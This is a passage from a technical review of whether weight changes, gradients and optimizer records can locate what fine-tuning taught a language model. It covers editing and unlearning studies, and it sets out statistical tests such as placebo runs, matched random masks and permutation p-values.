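Xu also trained one model on all four tasks at once. The model learned every task, but the update directions had only 0.1 to 0.9 times the effect of random directions. Directions from each task's own gradient had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. Xu attributes the failure of the update directions to momentum, Adam's rescaling, weight decay, and conflicts between the four tasks. The comparison switches both from updates to gradients and from all tasks to one, so it can't show how much each change contributes.

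Gradients have large ratios partly because a weight's gradient and the feature measure are calculated from many of the same derivatives, by the chain rule, so a step along the gradient is bound to have a large effect on the features. Xu calls the result "near-tautologically large" for a single gradient, which had a ratio of 648 on addition. Averaging over 20 saves reduced the ratio to 212, and averaging over 40 reduced it to 140.

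Weight decay was also far stronger than in typical fine-tuning. At Xu's settings, it shrank every weight by about 2.5% between consecutive checkpoints. Updates in ordinary fine-tuning may therefore follow the gradients more closely than they did here.

Xu then tested whether the gradient directions were needed for learning. One training version restricted attention gradients to the three chosen directions, and another removed those directions from the gradients. The controls did the same with three random directions, redrawn at each step. The table gives the average number of steps until the model could solve new addition problems.

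| Attention gradients used | Steps |
|---|---|
| All | 3,358 |
| Only the three gradient directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |
| All except the three gradient directions | 3,300 |
| All except three random directions | 3,358 |

Random directions sped up learning as much as the chosen ones, and removing the chosen ones did no harm. The directions with high ratios were therefore not necessary for learning the task. The rest of the model trained normally throughout, so the attention weights may have needed little training. In that case, the test provides little evidence about directions in the other weights.

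### Channels that changed and channels that respond differently

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared weight changes with activations using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which come from the same base model. The study divided each model into about 1.75 million channels. A channel is one output of a matrix or other trainable layer, together with the weights that produce it.

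They ran both models on 1,500 questions for each combination of subject and language and ranked the channels by the average difference in activation between the models. They also ranked the channels by the L2 norm of the difference in weights. The table shows how many of the top 1% of channels by activation difference were also in the top 1% by weight difference.

| Questions | Overlap |
|---|---|
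| English maths | 4.7% |
| English science | 5.4% |
| Arabic maths | 5.6% |
| Arabic science | 3.8% |
| Expected by chance | 1.0% |

If two masks each select 1% of the channels at random, on average 1% of the channels in one mask will also be in the other. The observed overlap is about four to six times higher, but about 95% of the channels in each mask are missing from the other.

Some of the mismatch comes from how Jin and colleagues measured weight differences. A channel in a normalization layer has only one weight, while each output of the last feed-forward matrix in a block has 18,944. If every weight changed by the same amount, the larger channel's score would be about 138 times the smaller one's. Ranking channels within each type of layer, or using the average change per weight, would be a fairer test.

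The overlap could also be above 1% without any agreement about individual channels. If both methods tend to select channels from the same layers, random selections from those layers will overlap more than random selections from the whole model, so the chance rate should come from random controls matched by layer.

The weight ranking was the same for all four kinds of question, but the activation rankings differed. The top channels for English maths and Arabic science overlapped by only 21%, so no single weight ranking could match both lists closely. The top channels for Arabic maths and Arabic science overlapped by 81%, which suggests that the activation rankings depended more on language than on subject.

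Jin and colleagues compared activations between the models but did not patch them for this test. A channel can respond very differently in two models without affecting the answer. Both models had also moved away from their common base, so the weight difference isn't the displacement from one fine-tuning run. The result is best read as a warning that large weight differences and large activation differences often occur in different places.

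### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues studied connections instead of channels. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five maths tasks that it initially did poorly on. At several points during training, they scored the connections between components using attribution patching with integrated gradients, and kept the top 5% as the circuit for the task.

The circuits reproduced at least 77% of the full model's behaviour both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, most of the model's answers were wrong, so the initial circuit contains the parts of the model used to attempt the task, which may differ from those later used to answer correctly.

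In the three tasks they highlight, the set of connections in the circuit changed two to three times as fast as the set of components. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. This would help explain why update maps and component maps disagree, since a component can stay important while the weights connecting it to others change.

The measure exaggerates the difference, though. A component normally stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so components tend to change less than connections even if the scores change at random. Repeating the measurement with different examples but the same model would show how much of the change is noise.

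A connection also differs from a weight because its strength depends on both the weights that produce the sending component's output and the weights the receiving component applies to it. Wang and colleagues used the changes in connections to decide which layers should get larger LoRA matrices, not to pick out individual weights. They report an average gain of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA.

### Choosing what to train from initial gradients

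Sehanobish and Lovering connect gradients more closely to individual trained parameters. They froze the LoRA matrix A, started B at zero, and trained only a small selection of the entries in B, chosen by average gradient before training, by average squared gradient before training, or at random. Supervised fine-tuning used general instructions and seven tests, and reinforcement learning with GRPO used GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent.

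| Model and training | Before | Random entries | Average gradient | Average squared gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |

In supervised fine-tuning, random entries did almost as well as the chosen ones. With GRPO, random entries barely improved the Qwen models, while the chosen entries did about as well as full LoRA. The difference between random and chosen entries was smaller in models that already followed instructions. On another maths benchmark, random entries gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct most of the possible improvement.

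Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients were. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so almost any entry could make steady progress. With GRPO, the similarity was close to zero, and only a few entries had gradients that pointed the same way often enough to add up. The chosen entries also moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones under GRPO, so gradient size and displacement partly match in that case.

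These results concern trainability. A separate experiment tested necessity by setting entries of a fully trained B to zero, their value before training. Zeroing the entries with the highest average squared gradients reduced accuracy faster than zeroing random entries in all four settings. The largest gap was 12.2 points, in a 7B model that full LoRA had improved by 21.6 points.

This is some of the best evidence that gradients can identify the changes a trained model needs. But the random entries were spread over the whole model, while 70% to 98% of the chosen ones were in the first five layers. The value matrices hold about 1% of B's entries but contained 21% to 39% of the chosen ones. A comparison with random entries from the same matrices would show whether the gradients identified the right entries or only the right matrices.

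The preference for value matrices agrees with the map that Mahdavinia and colleagues made from v and displacement in Llama, but the layers differ. Their map kept the most changes in the middle of the model.

The same problem affects the overlap between tasks. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, selections from different maths datasets shared about 30% of their entries, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. That chance rate is too low if it treats all entries as equally likely. The preference for certain types of matrix would by itself raise the overlap between random selections to roughly 9 times the simple chance rate in the 3B model and 12 times in the 7B model. The twelvefold excess in the 1.5B model could therefore come largely from the same preference.

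### Predicting what the finished model will use

Chen, Zhu and Wang tried to predict, before fine-tuning, which components a model would use afterwards. Their method starts with a brief trial run on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, Δθ. They then estimate how each component's attribution-patching score E would change if the weights continued in the same direction for K times the distance:

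```
predicted E = E(θ) + ½ [ S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ) ] · KΔθ
```

S is the gradient of the score E with respect to the weights. The formula averages this gradient at the start and end of the predicted path and multiplies the average by the distance. Because the right distance is unknown, the predictions for ten values of K are averaged.

They tested the method by fully fine-tuning Mistral-7B and finding the 50 components with the highest scores. A component is one matrix in an attention head or feed-forward block. The table shows the percentage of the finished model's top 50 components that each earlier map included.

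| Task | Model before fine-tuning | Model after the trial run | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Identifying who receives something | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Completing code documentation | 24 | 22 | 28 |

They don't give a chance rate, but Mistral-7B has roughly 2,700 to 4,200 such components, depending on how you count the key and value matrices that several heads share. Two random sets of 50 would therefore overlap by only 1% to 2%. Even the map from before fine-tuning does much better than chance, though it misses about four fifths of the components that rank highest afterwards. The prediction still misses about two thirds of them.

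Attribution patching worked no better on the model after the trial run than on the original model. The direction of the early update helped only when Chen, Zhu and Wang extended it and calculated its effect on the scores. For the highest-ranked components, this change was at least ten times as large as the original score. An update can therefore contain useful information about what a model will later use, even if ranking weights by update size would not reveal it.

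Chen, Zhu and Wang found a suitable range of K for each task by comparing predictions with the finished model, so the prediction was not fully blind. The top-50 measure also counts all components equally. In one analysis, the top 10 accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect, so missing one of them would matter far more than missing several of the other 40.

There is also no measure of how much agreement is possible. If two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds shared only 40% of their top components, a prediction that found 36% would be nearly as good as a second run, but it would be poor if the runs shared 90%.

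## Does acting on the located weights work better than acting elsewhere?

Developers often want to locate a fact or skill so that they can change it. Model editing replaces a learned fact, and unlearning removes knowledge or a skill while leaving the rest of the model intact. Both often start by finding the responsible weights and then train only those. But even correctly located weights may not be the best ones to train. In experiments so far, the choice of weights makes little difference to whether a change succeeds on the prompts used to make it. It sometimes matters much more for whether the change carries over to other prompts, harms other abilities or survives further training.

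### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the subject's name and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back the right answer supposedly carry the fact. They then edited each fact at different layers with ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

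If editing a fact where it is stored helps, edits should work better in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. They also tried four editing methods, including fine-tuning with Adam, on five kinds of problem, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2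 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

### Edits succeed almost anywhere

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested many more locations in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 factual edits, training only one layer or one part of a layer each time. For LLaMA3-8B, this meant 160 runs. Nearly every location gave near-perfect success on the edited questions. This is less surprising given that a single feed-forward matrix in LLaMA3-8B has about 59 million weights, which is plenty for memorizing 1,000 short answers.

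Other measures depended more on where the edit was made. Edits in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, carried over best to rephrased questions, while edits to single feed-forward matrices in later layers did the least damage to general abilities. Training the whole model or several layers together worked so poorly that Yang and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Restricting training therefore helped, though many different restrictions worked.

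The training procedure could matter more than the location of the trained weights. Earlier editing methods finished training on each edit before starting the next. When Yang and colleagues instead made repeated passes through all the edits, one method's success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 41% to 100%, even though it trained the same weights.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Causal tracing may simply point to the wrong layers, in which case its failure doesn't count against a correct map. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They used questions and answers about invented authors:

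1. Fine-tune a model on 90% of the data, with all weights trainable.
2. Pick a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons. Teach the model the remaining data by training only the weights through which those neurons write their output.
3. Make the model forget the remaining data by training either those same weights or an equally large random set of other neurons' output weights.

The table gives a score for how well the model kept the rest of its knowledge as it forgot, where higher is better.

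| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, storage weights | Llama 3.1 8B, other weights | OLMo 2 7B, storage weights | OLMo 2 7B, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA (gradient ascent) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO (preference training) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO (preference training) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU (scrambles activations) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

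Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage. Each setting used five random seeds, and scores had a spread of 0.01 to 0.03 between seeds, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Any effect of location was small compared with that of the unlearning method, which changed the score by up to 0.2.

Lee and colleagues also tested three published localization methods on two models trained in the ordinary way. In both, a random 10% of neurons scored higher than the 10% chosen by any of the three methods. The researchers had adapted two of the methods to select whole neurons, which may have weakened those two.

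In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known places. Their localization score identified where a fact had been planted with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that was the better place to remove it in only 17 of 36 cases. Removal through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, regardless of where they had been planted. If about half the facts had been planted through LoRA, that result alone would make the planted location the better one about half the time, so the 17 of 36 figure adds little.

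The best location also depended on the unlearning method. Qian and colleagues selected weights separately for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and the two selections shared only about a quarter of their weights. A map from a past fine-tuning run can't reflect this difference, because it is the same whichever unlearning method someone later picks.

### Four localization methods against untargeted edits

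In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for edits that remove a capability, spare related skills and withstand attempts to restore it. None of the four localization methods they tried clearly beat edits that ignored location.

- **Parts of weight matrices, film directors.** In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the located parts lowered accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.68 before it damaged knowledge of other films. It was more selective than deleting random parts, clearly in one run and slightly in another. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects at that point.
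- **Parts of weight matrices, world knowledge.** In a model of 67 million weights, they tried six settings on 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged other facts or general text.
- **Internal features.** In Gemma-2-2b, edits to features linked to Harry Potter or Ireland resisted relearning better than comparable RMU edits. Several edits to random features resisted it too, although they had removed less to begin with.
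- **Word entries.** Resetting the embeddings of 140 names in the 67-million-weight model cut recall of the related facts to 0.06. Copying in entries from another model restored it to between 0.77 and 0.82, but those entries bring facts of their own.

The random controls for the Gemma test were incomplete and didn't do the same amount of damage as the located edits. The resistance to relearning could therefore come from the type of edit, the choice of features or both. Overall, the tests didn't show a benefit from acting on the located weights, though one may still exist.

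Proud and Fram's tests on the programming language Perl suggest that the number of layers edited affects the side effects. In all five runs, they could use RMU on a single layer of Qwen3-8B to remove about half of the model's Perl ability while keeping damage to Python, Bash and general text within their limits. Edits to more layers achieved this in at most two of five runs. However, they had picked the single layer with hindsight, and the wider edits also differed in strength. Training on eight examples restored at least half of the ability lost in the edits that stayed within these limits.

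### Where location made a difference

The best evidence for localization comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish the feed-forward layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers for athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change the sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Their comparisons included fine-tuning equally large sets of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, all feed-forward layers, and the whole model.

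The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40% more often than with the other methods. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This retraining brought back about 20% of the old knowledge after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

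The advantage didn't appear when the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf; most choices of weights did about equally well. The relearning result also comes from a single task, because in the others the old facts came back too easily or not at all, wherever the edits were made. Guo and colleagues also showed that classifiers applied to the activations picked the old sport less often after lookup edits than after any other edits, especially in the early layers. This evidence is partly circular, because they had used the same kind of classifier to choose the layers.

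Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, choose one layer for all edits by comparing gradients:

```
score of layer L = sum over example edits of
    (gradient for the old answer in L) · (gradient for the new answer in L)
```

Each layer's score is the dot product of the two gradients. It is high where both gradients are large and point the same way, which means the old and new answers depend on the same weights. The table gives percentage scores for a variant of ROME applied to the chosen layer, alongside its average over three random layers.

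| Model | Layer | Edited question | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Chosen | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Chosen | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | Chosen | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

The gains were largest on rephrased questions. In two of the three models, though, the edits disturbed unrelated facts slightly more. The random baseline also averages only three layers, so one bad layer can pull it down. The advantage over causal tracing was much smaller, about 2% on a combined score in GPT-2 XL.

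These results fit those of Hase and colleagues better than they first appear to. Datta and colleagues found that editing the same layer for every fact worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each one, and that good layers differed between models but little between datasets. Both studies suggest that the best layer to edit depends mainly on the model, and that locating the individual fact adds little.

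### Why a location can matter later

A toy model shows how an edit can succeed anywhere and still depend on location. Suppose a fact contributes *a* to the model's output, and the weights that control the phrasing of direct answers contribute *b*. For multiple-choice questions, *c* replaces *b*. A second fact contributes *d*. At first, *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, and an output of 1 means the model gives the original answer. The goal is to reduce the first fact's output to 0.

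| Edit | First fact, direct question (a + b) | First fact, multiple choice (a + c) | Second fact, direct question (d + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower a by 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower b by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both edits work perfectly on the direct question, but lowering b leaves the first fact available in another format and damages the second fact. It is also easy to undo, because retraining on the second fact alone raises b again and restores the first fact. Guo and colleagues explain their results similarly. They argue that causal tracing favours the components that produce the answer, so the knowledge itself survives the edit.

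Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but didn't try to retrain the forgotten material, so their experiment could have missed a difference in durability. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested durability in models whose storage locations were known. They trained OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion weights on personal details of groups of invented people, and let training on each group change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and counted how many forgotten profiles leaked. For email addresses, restricting unlearning to the true storage weights led to the fewest leaks.

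For the numeric fields, however, SimNPO resisted the attack just as well without information about the location. In the test on email addresses, the weights SimNPO changed matched the storage weights barely better than chance. The main comparison also lacks a random mask of the same size, so the benefit for email addresses could come from training fewer weights or from the different unlearning method used with the true location. Repeating the test with Lee and colleagues' random region would separate these explanations.

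Tests of durability also need to use the number format the model will run in, because rounding can erase much of what a weak attack recovers and make a fragile edit look durable. In Proud and Fram's gentlest attempt to restore Perl, 82% of the recovered ability disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16-bit precision. At learning rates of 0.00001 and above, almost all of the recovered ability remained.

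### What this implies for optimizer records

None of these studies chose weights using m, v, net displacement or any other record of a fine-tuning run. Hase and colleagues used Adam to make some of their edits, but not to decide where to make them. Qian and colleagues ranked groups of weights by the predicted effect of the planned unlearning step, deliberately leaving out Adam's rescaling. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used activation patching to choose modules, then selected weights within them by the product of weight and gradient. It claimed a causal role only for the modules.

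Some unlearning methods use optimizer records to adjust updates rather than to locate weights. *DualOptim+* (2026) keeps partly separate records for forgetting and retaining to steer the updates. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses v to rescale gradients, but it chooses which layers to change by how near they are to the output.

Any conclusion about update signatures is therefore drawn by analogy. The analogy is strongest for Lee and colleagues' experiment, because its result doesn't depend on how the weights were located. If training the true storage weights has no advantage, using a signature to identify them perfectly wouldn't give one either, at least on the measures Lee and colleagues used.

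Reverting weights differs from training them because it restores old values instead of searching for new ones. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, only the storage weights changed while the model learned the material it would later have to forget. Returning them to their earlier values would remove that material completely, and there were no other changes from that step to revert. A map of the located weights can therefore be decisive for choosing what to revert even if it is useless for choosing what to train. However, ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so reverting only the marked ones leaves the other changes in place. In the CLIP experiments by Liao and colleagues, those remaining changes sometimes preserved all of the new accuracy.

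## What tests should a signature pass before it guides a decision?

A signature can suit one purpose and not another, so researchers have to test it for the use they intend. The table lists nine tests and the mistake each can catch, though few uses need all nine.

| Test | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the metric in advance | Reporting the best of many attempts |
| Repeat with new seeds, data, learning rates and optimizers | Taking an accident of one run for a property of the task |
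| Placebo fine-tuning | Taking the base model or the text format for the skill |
| Grafting and reversion against random masks | Crediting a choice of weights that similar choices would match |
| Tests of other abilities | Calling general damage a targeted effect |
| Comparison with cheaper scores | Crediting optimizer records with what two checkpoints already show |
| Prediction on new data | Explaining only results that are already known |
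| Recovery of a planted location | Trusting a method that misses a skill in a known place |
| Exchange of optimizer records | Treating the record as the cause of what the weights do |

### Write down the claim first

One falsifiable claim is that, in Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths with AdamW, grafting the 5% of weights with the highest v × Δw² recovers more of the improvement in loss on new problems than grafting matched random masks, and reverting those top-scoring weights loses more of it than reverting the random ones. The claim specifies the model, optimizer, score, density, metric and comparison before anyone sees a result.

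Without such a commitment, it is easy to find a spurious result. Six statistics from an Adam run, each tried at five densities on three benchmarks, give 90 results. If no mask were better than random, four or five would still reach p < 0.05 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, where some activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at p < 0.05.

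Fixing the cut-offs in advance also makes failures clear. Liao and colleagues did this in the CLIP study, so their results clearly count against their original hypothesis.

### Repeat the run and exchange masks

Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds and a new sample of the data shows how much a signature varies by chance. Changing the learning rate and the optimizer shows how much of it comes from the training recipe. A signature that appears only with Adam can still be useful, but it describes Adam runs rather than the task in general.

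Comparing two maps by counting the weights that both select can mislead, as Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*. They looked for the weights behind coding in three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight by its size times its gradient on code, took the top 0.1% to 1%, and dropped any that also ranked at the top for Wikipedia text. They then compared each model with six compressed versions of it, and a fully fine-tuned version of each with a LoRA version, which gave 21 pairs of models.

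When Kum and colleagues set the originally selected weights to zero in the altered models, scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell to or near zero in almost every case. Zeroing the weights in control masks, which had the same number of weights in each matrix and similar weight sizes, left 61% to 115% of the score. But when they repeated the selection on the altered models, it recovered only 22% to 73% of the original weights, with a median of about 60%. Repeating the selection on the same model with different text samples recovered at least 92.7% on average, so sampling doesn't explain the change. Someone who looked only at overlap would have wrongly concluded that the original map no longer worked.

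One reason is that a mask has a sharp cut-off. Two sets of normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9 share only about half of their top 0.5%, because many weights near the cut-off fall on different sides of it in the two sets. In 20 of the 21 pairs, zeroing the weights that were selected both times did more damage than zeroing either the dropped or the newly selected ones. Zeroing these shared weights alone reduced the HumanEval score to zero in only 4 pairs, so the dropped weights often mattered too.

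The study covers only mild changes, with one run per condition. None of the changes taught the models to code, so the result concerns an ability the models had throughout. A map of a newly learned ability could be less stable.

Exchanging masks between runs tests stability better than measuring how much the masks overlap. A researcher uses the mask from run A to choose which of run B's weight changes to graft. If this recovers about as much task performance as B's own mask, the location is stable enough for practical use, even if the two masks share few weights. If it recovers much less, the two runs may have learned the task in different places.

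Training runs that start from different random weights can reach different solutions. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers on two tasks in arithmetic modulo 59, with 32 seeds per task. Truong compared their solutions by which frequencies were strongest in the token embeddings. The average similarity between seeds was only about 0.2, where 1 means identical. Fine-tuning runs that share a base model probably agree more.

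### Placebo fine-tuning

A placebo run keeps everything about the fine-tuning except the skill. This test follows *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks with randomized weights and maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

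Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, gave almost the same maps after all the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, so they could look convincing without containing information about what the network had learned.

After randomization, integrated gradients maps still looked like the originals and their absolute scores still ranked pixels similarly, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the outline of the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. The score v × Δw² could have a similar weakness, because v is much the same on every task and can dominate the product. The score also has no sign, so a comparison with a placebo run should include the signed displacements.

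For a language model, the simplest placebo is a training run on questions paired with the answers to other questions. This keeps the vocabulary, lengths and chat format the same. It works well for short answers, but a worked maths solution still contains valid reasoning when it follows the wrong question. For maths, the steps therefore need to be scrambled too, and the researcher should check that the placebo model has not improved at maths. Training on an unrelated task in the same format is also a useful placebo. A run that differs from the original only in its learning-rate schedule is not a useful placebo, because it also learns the skill.

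Shuffled data can produce larger and noisier gradients than real data, especially in a single pass over the data, when the model can't memorize the wrong answers. Rankings of v within each matrix are therefore easier to compare than its raw values. The most direct comparison is again to swap masks, using the placebo run's mask to choose which changes from the real run to graft. If the placebo mask recovers nearly as much as the real one, the signature mostly reflects the base model or the format.

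A placebo test can also support a map of task-relevant weights. When Liao and colleagues replaced financial captions with generic text and kept the images and settings the same, the number of attention heads with finance-related changes fell from 41 to zero.

### Random masks and the lowest possible p-value

As the CLIP study showed, even random masks can recover a large part of an ability, so grafting and reversion need matched random controls. Depending on the claim, these may need to match more than the number of weights in each matrix:

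- **Size of the changes.** For a mask of the largest displacements, the random mask has to include more weights, until its total squared change is the same.
- **Original weight size.** This matters for ablation and for tests of trainability.
- **Whole rows.** If a mask mostly keeps or reverts whole rows, as Fast Fisher Grafting often does in some layers, the control should select whole rows too. Otherwise the test can't tell a good choice of rows from the advantage of keeping rows together.

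The number of random masks limits how strong the evidence can be. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the exact p-value for this kind of test. If b of N random masks do at least as well as the mask under test, then

```
p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)
```

If the tested mask is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with N random masks, so it comes first with probability 1/(N + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 with 19 random masks and 0.01 with 99. The CLIP study used ten random masks in each setting, so it could not have obtained a p-value below 0.09 in any one setting.

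Dividing b by N instead gives p-values that are too low, sometimes zero. With 20 random masks, a researcher who accepts any b/N up to 0.05 would accept a useless mask whenever at most one random mask beat it. That happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

Testing several densities requires more random masks. If a researcher tries three and would report success at any of them, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, and reaching that threshold takes at least 59 random masks. No correction is needed when the claim requires both grafting and reversion to succeed, because requiring a second success makes a false positive less likely.

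These p-values account only for chance in drawing the random masks for one fine-tuned model. Even a million random masks can't show that the result would hold in another run, so the number of independent runs also matters. If a mask and its rival were equally likely to win each run, the mask would win all five of five runs with probability 1/32, or about 0.03, and at least four of five with probability 0.19.

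### Damage to other abilities

An edit that removes an ability may have damaged the model in general. The table shows what happened to Llama 3.1 8B when Kum and colleagues zeroed either the coding weights they had selected at the 0.5% setting or a matched control. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Weights set to zero | Coding (HumanEval) | Maths (GSM8K) | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
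| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| Coding weights | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |

The control shows that the choice of weights matters, but the model also lost more than three quarters of its maths score. The selection had excluded weights that matter for Wikipedia text but not those that matter for maths. Kum and colleagues therefore call the region biased towards code, not exclusive to it. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the coding weights lowered the maths score from 54.0 to 32.0, but the control also lowered it to 39.0, so much of that loss comes from removing so many weights of that size.

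Side effects are also common when the target is as small as one memorized passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, looked for the neurons behind such passages. With their best method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made it forget 57.7% of the target passage on average. But none of the five methods they tested could reliably erase one passage without harming the model's memory of others. A useful test therefore includes abilities close to the target, where unintended damage is most likely.

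### A worked design

Suppose a developer who is merging models wants to know whether the score v × Δw² is useful enough to justify saving v. The developer plans to fix the density at 5%, measure the share of the improvement in loss on 2,000 new maths problems, and consider v worth saving only if the score beats displacement by at least five percentage points.

The developer fine-tunes the base model five times with different seeds and data samples, and does five placebo runs with scrambled solutions. For each real run, they draw 99 random masks with the same number of weights in each matrix as the signature and similar sizes of change. Testing every random mask by both grafting and reversion takes 5 × 99 × 2 = 990 edited models. With 2,000 problems each, that is about two million forward passes, with no text generation because the metric is loss.

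The table gives made-up results, averaged over the five runs. The gradient snapshot is a single average gradient of the original model on the task examples, multiplied by displacement.

| How the 5% of weights were chosen | Improvement recovered by grafting | Improvement lost by reverting |
|---|---|---|
| v × squared displacement | 70% | 20% |
| Displacement | 64% | 16% |
| Gradient snapshot × displacement | 60% | 14% |
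| Mask from a placebo run | 58% | 12% |
| Best of 99 random masks | 36% | 4% |
| Largest original weights | 19% | 1% |

If the v-based mask beats all 99 random masks in both tests in every run, each p-value is 0.01. But the placebo mask recovers 58% even though the placebo model learned no maths, so most of the v-based mask's advantage over random masks comes from something the real and placebo runs share. Only the remaining 12 points depend on training on the real task.

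Displacement comes within six points, which is just above the developer's limit. If the v-based mask also does better in all five runs, the developer has reasonable grounds for saving v when merging models of this kind. The same results would not support the claim that the model does maths in these weights.

Ranking weights across the whole model lets v × Δw² select more weights from some matrices than displacement does, which may explain its six-point advantage. A further comparison could test this by selecting 5% of the weights from every matrix with each score. If the advantage disappears, v is useful for choosing matrices but adds little about individual weights.

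### Predict a result on new data

A good explanation of a map should predict something its author has not yet seen. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, and searched for the smallest set of units that could perform each of 20 simple tasks.

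One task was to close a list with the right number of brackets. Gao and colleagues examined the units and found that the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made the predicted mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

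The prediction is stronger evidence than the circuits' ability to do the tasks on their own, because the search had chosen units for that ability. Removing the circuits also severely harmed performance, which the search did not guarantee.

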